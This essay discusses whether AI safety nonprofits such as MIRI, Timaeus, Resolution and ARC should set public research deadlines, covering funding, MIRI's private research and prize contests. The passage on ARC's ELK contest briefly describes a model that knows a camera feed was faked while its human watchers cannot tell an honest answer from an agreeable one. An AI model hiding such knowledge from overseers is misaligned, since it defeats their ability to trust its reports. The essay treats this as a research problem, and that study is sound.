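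Unlike a company, which answers to many customers and investors, a nonprofit may depend on one or two funders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, received roughly two-thirds of its 2020 funding from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). A foundation that gives $4.38 million in a year can refuse to renew the grant. It can also ask to see the research plan, so it learns little from a public deadline. Small donors learn more from one because nobody briefs them privately.

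Nonprofit teams are also small. Timaeus, an interpretability group, started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and had only eight people when it reviewed its work in 2024. A team that size can agree on priorities in one conversation, so it has less need for public dates to get departments to cooperate, which is Anthropic's main argument for them. Its dates would also be less reliable, since losing two researchers would remove a quarter of the staff.

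A company can hold back a model until the safety work is finished, which gives everyone there a reason to want it finished. A nonprofit has no product launch to set its schedule, and nothing else has to wait if its research is late. But it also has no product team competing for its chips, so its researchers have less need for a public promise to protect their work.

The biggest difference is that a nonprofit's survival may depend on one grant. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked donors for enough money to extend its runway, the time until its money ran out, from six months to about a year. If a group in that position promises a result in five months and misses the deadline, it will have to explain the failure just as it asks for more money.

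This can deter even a serious group. In the earlier example, a serious group with a 40% chance of missing its deadline gained 10 by announcing it and lost 6 on average. If a miss also brings a one-in-five chance of losing a grant worth 100 to the group, the average loss rises to 14. The group is then better off keeping quiet or picking a date so easy that outsiders learn nothing from it.

### MIRI's private research

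In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI, as an alternative to the usual methods of training neural networks. It wanted systems that people could understand and align from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay inside the organization unless somebody specifically decided to release them.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave several reasons for keeping research private. Ideas about how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. Researchers who expected to publish were shying away from such ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. Soares compared these ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few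 equations.

MIRI expected this privacy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers would be harder, MIRI would get less scientific feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. MIRI still thought the policy would speed up its research overall.

A public research deadline would have fitted badly with this policy, because to name a result that outsiders could check, MIRI would have had to reveal part of the approach it wanted to keep private. MIRI wrote that "haste is essential" and hoped to resolve enough basic confusions before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it was quite uncertain when AGI would arrive.

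MIRI was willing to set dates for other things, such as hiring. Its public goal was to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and late in 2018 it reported that it had added two. By May 2019 it had added three and thought six to eight was the most likely total, according to its *2018 in Review* (2019). Anyone can count new employees, and publishing the count discloses nothing about the research.

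### Reporting failure without a deadline

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed." Neither he nor MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Although no deadline had passed, they thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive, and that they should look for a plan with a better chance of success. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others explored new ideas.

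So an organization can admit failure without a public deadline forcing it to. MIRI could easily have kept quiet, because outsiders couldn't tell how the research was going. But the admission was probably a smaller financial risk for MIRI than it would have been for a poorer group. MIRI had already raised more than $6 million that year, and it decided not to hold a formal fundraiser until its plans were more solid.

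MIRI also left many details of the project out of its report. Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. Since the details were private, other researchers could not help him find out, and they might later spend years on the same idea.

A deadline might also have brought the decision forward. In December 2019 MIRI described "steady progress" but was already disappointed with the concrete results. If it had decided in 2017 what it should be able to demonstrate within two years, it would have had to face the question a year earlier. An internal deadline would have been enough. But stopping earlier might not have been right, since many at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory in 2020.

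In 2023 MIRI changed direction more drastically and began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, while politicians and the public had become more willing to listen. One person at MIRI added a dissent, arguing that the organization still had the most to offer in research. A long public research roadmap would have made this change more awkward, though MIRI had publicly abandoned a major project in 2020.

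MIRI's next prominent deadline was for fundraising. Its first fundraiser in six years aimed to raise $6 million by December 31 (MIRI, 2025). MIRI later reported receiving about $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, or 57% of the goal. Because the target specified an amount and a date, the shortfall would have been hard to obscure, and MIRI stated it openly.

### What other groups have put dates on

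Dated research goals are scarce at other nonprofits too. The table lists examples of what the groups have announced, apart from contests.

| Group | Public goal | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Ten new research staff | End of 2019 | Three added by May 2019 |
| MIRI | $6 million from a fundraiser | December 31, 2025 | About $3.4 million |
| Timaeus | Pilot a university course | Late 2024 | Unclear |
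| Timaeus | Finish a project on testing AI models | End of March 2025 | Unclear |
| Resolution | 40 to 80 full-time staff | Two years after its launch | Open |

Only the Timaeus project on testing models is a research goal, and it is closer to a forecast than a promise. Timaeus had proposed a series of projects on Manifund, a website where donors fund research and read updates on it. Timaeus later told donors that it had skipped to the last project, testing models using an understanding of their internal structure, because it had not received all the money it asked for and other research had opened up new possibilities. It was working with the British government's AI Security Institute and was "on track" to finish by the end of March 2025. One example with an unclear outcome cannot show whether such dates help.

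Timaeus has also reported progress in a way that needs no dates. When it started, it named the questions it was most unsure about, including whether singular learning theory, the branch of mathematics it relies on, would work for realistic neural networks, and whether the structure inside networks forms in sudden jumps during training. After four months, it explained how its research had reduced these uncertainties. Readers can judge from such a report whether a group has learned anything, and a negative answer counts as progress too. But this kind of reporting doesn't commit a group to reducing an uncertainty by any particular time.

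FAR.AI, a larger nonprofit, received over $30 million from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans that include supporting more than 20 research fellows a year and holding three workshops a year instead of two. These targets measure the organization's activity rather than its research findings. Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) do not appear to have published dated research goals, though ARC has set dates for contests.

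Resolution is the most surprising case, because its founders believe that time is very short, yet it set a date only for the size of its staff when it announced its plans. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, cofounded the group in 2026 to look for stronger reasons to trust that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which is the kind of belief that leads people to set need-based dates.

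Resolution's research strategy helps explain why. It is pursuing several lines of research at once, "all of which could fail," in the hope that at least one will work. If it had six, each with an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%, but it would miss a deadline for any one project 85% of the time. Resolution could set a date for the whole portfolio, but it would have to define a success that any of six quite different projects could achieve.

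Resolution also wants to find out whether alignment is harder than people think. A proof that a popular method cannot work would be valuable, because companies could drop the method and governments would have a stronger reason to slow AI development. That proof would count as a failure under a deadline for making the method work.

### Conditions agreed with funders

Funders can hold a group to account without a public deadline. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised the group $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on a combination of its hiring success and its need for computing power. The announcement does not specify how many people Resolution has to hire or by when, and neither condition requires a research result.

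A funder could also attach research milestones to a grant. For example, a foundation might give a group $1 million in two halves, paying the second after nine months if the group has tested its method on a large model and reported the results. If the researchers discovered in month four that the method fails even on small models, they could explain the problem to the foundation and agree to test a different method by month twelve. With a public deadline, they would have to explain the change publicly.

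Private milestones leave a group free to change its mind and let it discuss research that might be dangerous to publish. The funder can also withhold money if the group misses them, while public goals at AI companies usually have no such penalty.

But the public cannot see whether the group met its milestones, or whether the milestones were any good. A foundation that has praised a group for years may be reluctant to admit that it backed the wrong people. The problem is worse when a group has only one funder, as Resolution does at first, because nobody else with access to the plans has a reason to check them. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

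A foundation could recover some of the lost accountability by publishing the milestones when the grant ends, along with any changes and the reasons for them. The group would keep its flexibility during the research, and outsiders would eventually learn how often it met its commitments. Dangerous details would have to stay secret, but the number of milestones met would rarely be dangerous to publish.

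### Prizes with closing dates

A nonprofit can set a deadline for other people by offering a prize. ARC did this in early 2022 for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI model to answer honestly when it knows something that people do not. For example, a model might know that somebody has replaced a security camera's picture with a convincing fake. People watching the screen cannot tell a truthful answer from one that merely agrees with what they see. ARC wanted a way to train the model to report the fake.

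ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas submitted before February 15, with ARC as the judge. Entrants had to propose a training method that survived every objection ARC had already described, including any published earlier in the contest. They did not have to solve the problem, so a proposal could win even if a new objection would defeat it.

Most entrants seem to have waited, even though they had some reason to hurry because the standard could rise. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 distinct proposals from people who entered before January 14 and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. The closing date may have caused the late rush, though news of the contest was also spreading.

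ARC awarded a total of $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000, the amount ARC had reserved for a new idea it found especially promising or hard to defeat. The contest was therefore disappointing as a way to solve the problem, but it did well at getting people to study it, which ARC had called a major purpose.

ARC's more recent contest has a much clearer test. Entrants write a program that uses the settings of a random neural network to predict its average output with limited computing power. ARC hopes that such methods will eventually reveal rare, dangerous behavior that people would miss by running a model many times. The formula published by AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, multiplies a program's error by the share of the computing budget it uses, or by 0.5 if it uses less than half. Lower scores are better,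 so a program with an error of 4 that uses 80% of the budget, for a score of 3.2, loses to one with an error of 5 that uses half the budget, for a score of 2.5.

After the contest closes, an automatic grader runs each team's chosen program on networks nobody has seen. The scores decide $80,000 of the main $100,000 in prizes. ARC awards the other $20,000 at its discretion to the method it thinks most improves understanding, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. This separate award gives entrants a reason to care about more than the score, since a program full of carefully tuned numbers might score well without ARC learning anything from it.

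Such a contest has everything a good deadline needs, including a precise result, a date, a judge and a consequence, but the deadline applies to the entrants. ARC has promised to run the contest and pay the winners, not to solve its own research problem by October. The closing date also moved, from September 19, 2026, in the original timetable to October 17 in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

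Prizes spare a group's own researchers from abandoning a promising idea because a date is near, but they shift the risk to the entrants and take up the organizers' time. In ARC's 2022 contest, 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing. An earlier contest for alignment research ran for four rounds and attracted 40, 37, 12 and then 10 entries, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. Its organizers blamed a lack of prestige and the time the contest demanded of them.

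A group can offer this kind of prize only if it can describe what it wants. ARC said its earlier prizes had been for teaching or for less central problems, and that the way its research had developed now let it measure progress on some of its core problems. ARC needed years of work without a deadline before it could design a contest with a good deadline.

### Whether small groups should copy the labs' roadmaps

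During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader of its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked MIRI to list its recent work and what it had cost. The reader also asked which projects had failed and what they showed about MIRI's ability to carry out new ones. The reader argued that other nonprofits often change their plans and still answer such questions.

A MIRI employee replied that the organization needed to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money, and cited a research push in 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing.

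This is a reasonable defense of having no roadmap, but it does not answer the reader, who had mostly asked about the past. MIRI could list what it spent on each finished project, and why it stopped, without promising anything about the next one. But a group that writes such a list afterward can quietly redefine what it was trying to do.

The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances of success seemed "pretty calibrated," meaning that projects given a 20% chance succeed about a fifth of the time. Outsiders could check this if MIRI wrote down each project's aim and odds at the start, kept them sealed, and published them at the end. Donors would learn whether MIRI's leaders had good judgment, and researchers would not have to work toward a public date.

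People who want nonprofits to publish dated roadmaps can point out that these groups often ask AI companies to be more open. A group that criticizes Anthropic for retiring a goal is more convincing if it reports on its own goals. Public dates would also help small donors, who have no other way to follow the work, and might stop two groups from doing the same project.

These are good arguments for more openness, but a full roadmap is a burdensome way to achieve it. In a group of eight, the person who writes the quarterly update is probably also one of the researchers. A group near the end of its grant has the strongest reason to choose goals it is confident it can meet. That would be a particular loss because nonprofits can try ideas that companies neglect.

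The case for public dates becomes stronger as a nonprofit grows. Resolution plans to have several research divisions, each with its own director, so it may eventually have some of the coordination problems that Anthropic's Roadmap is supposed to solve. It also hopes to share its tools for automating research with other groups. A public release date would help those groups if they plan their work around the tools, and engineers can predict when a tool will be ready much better than mathematicians can predict when they will finish a proof.
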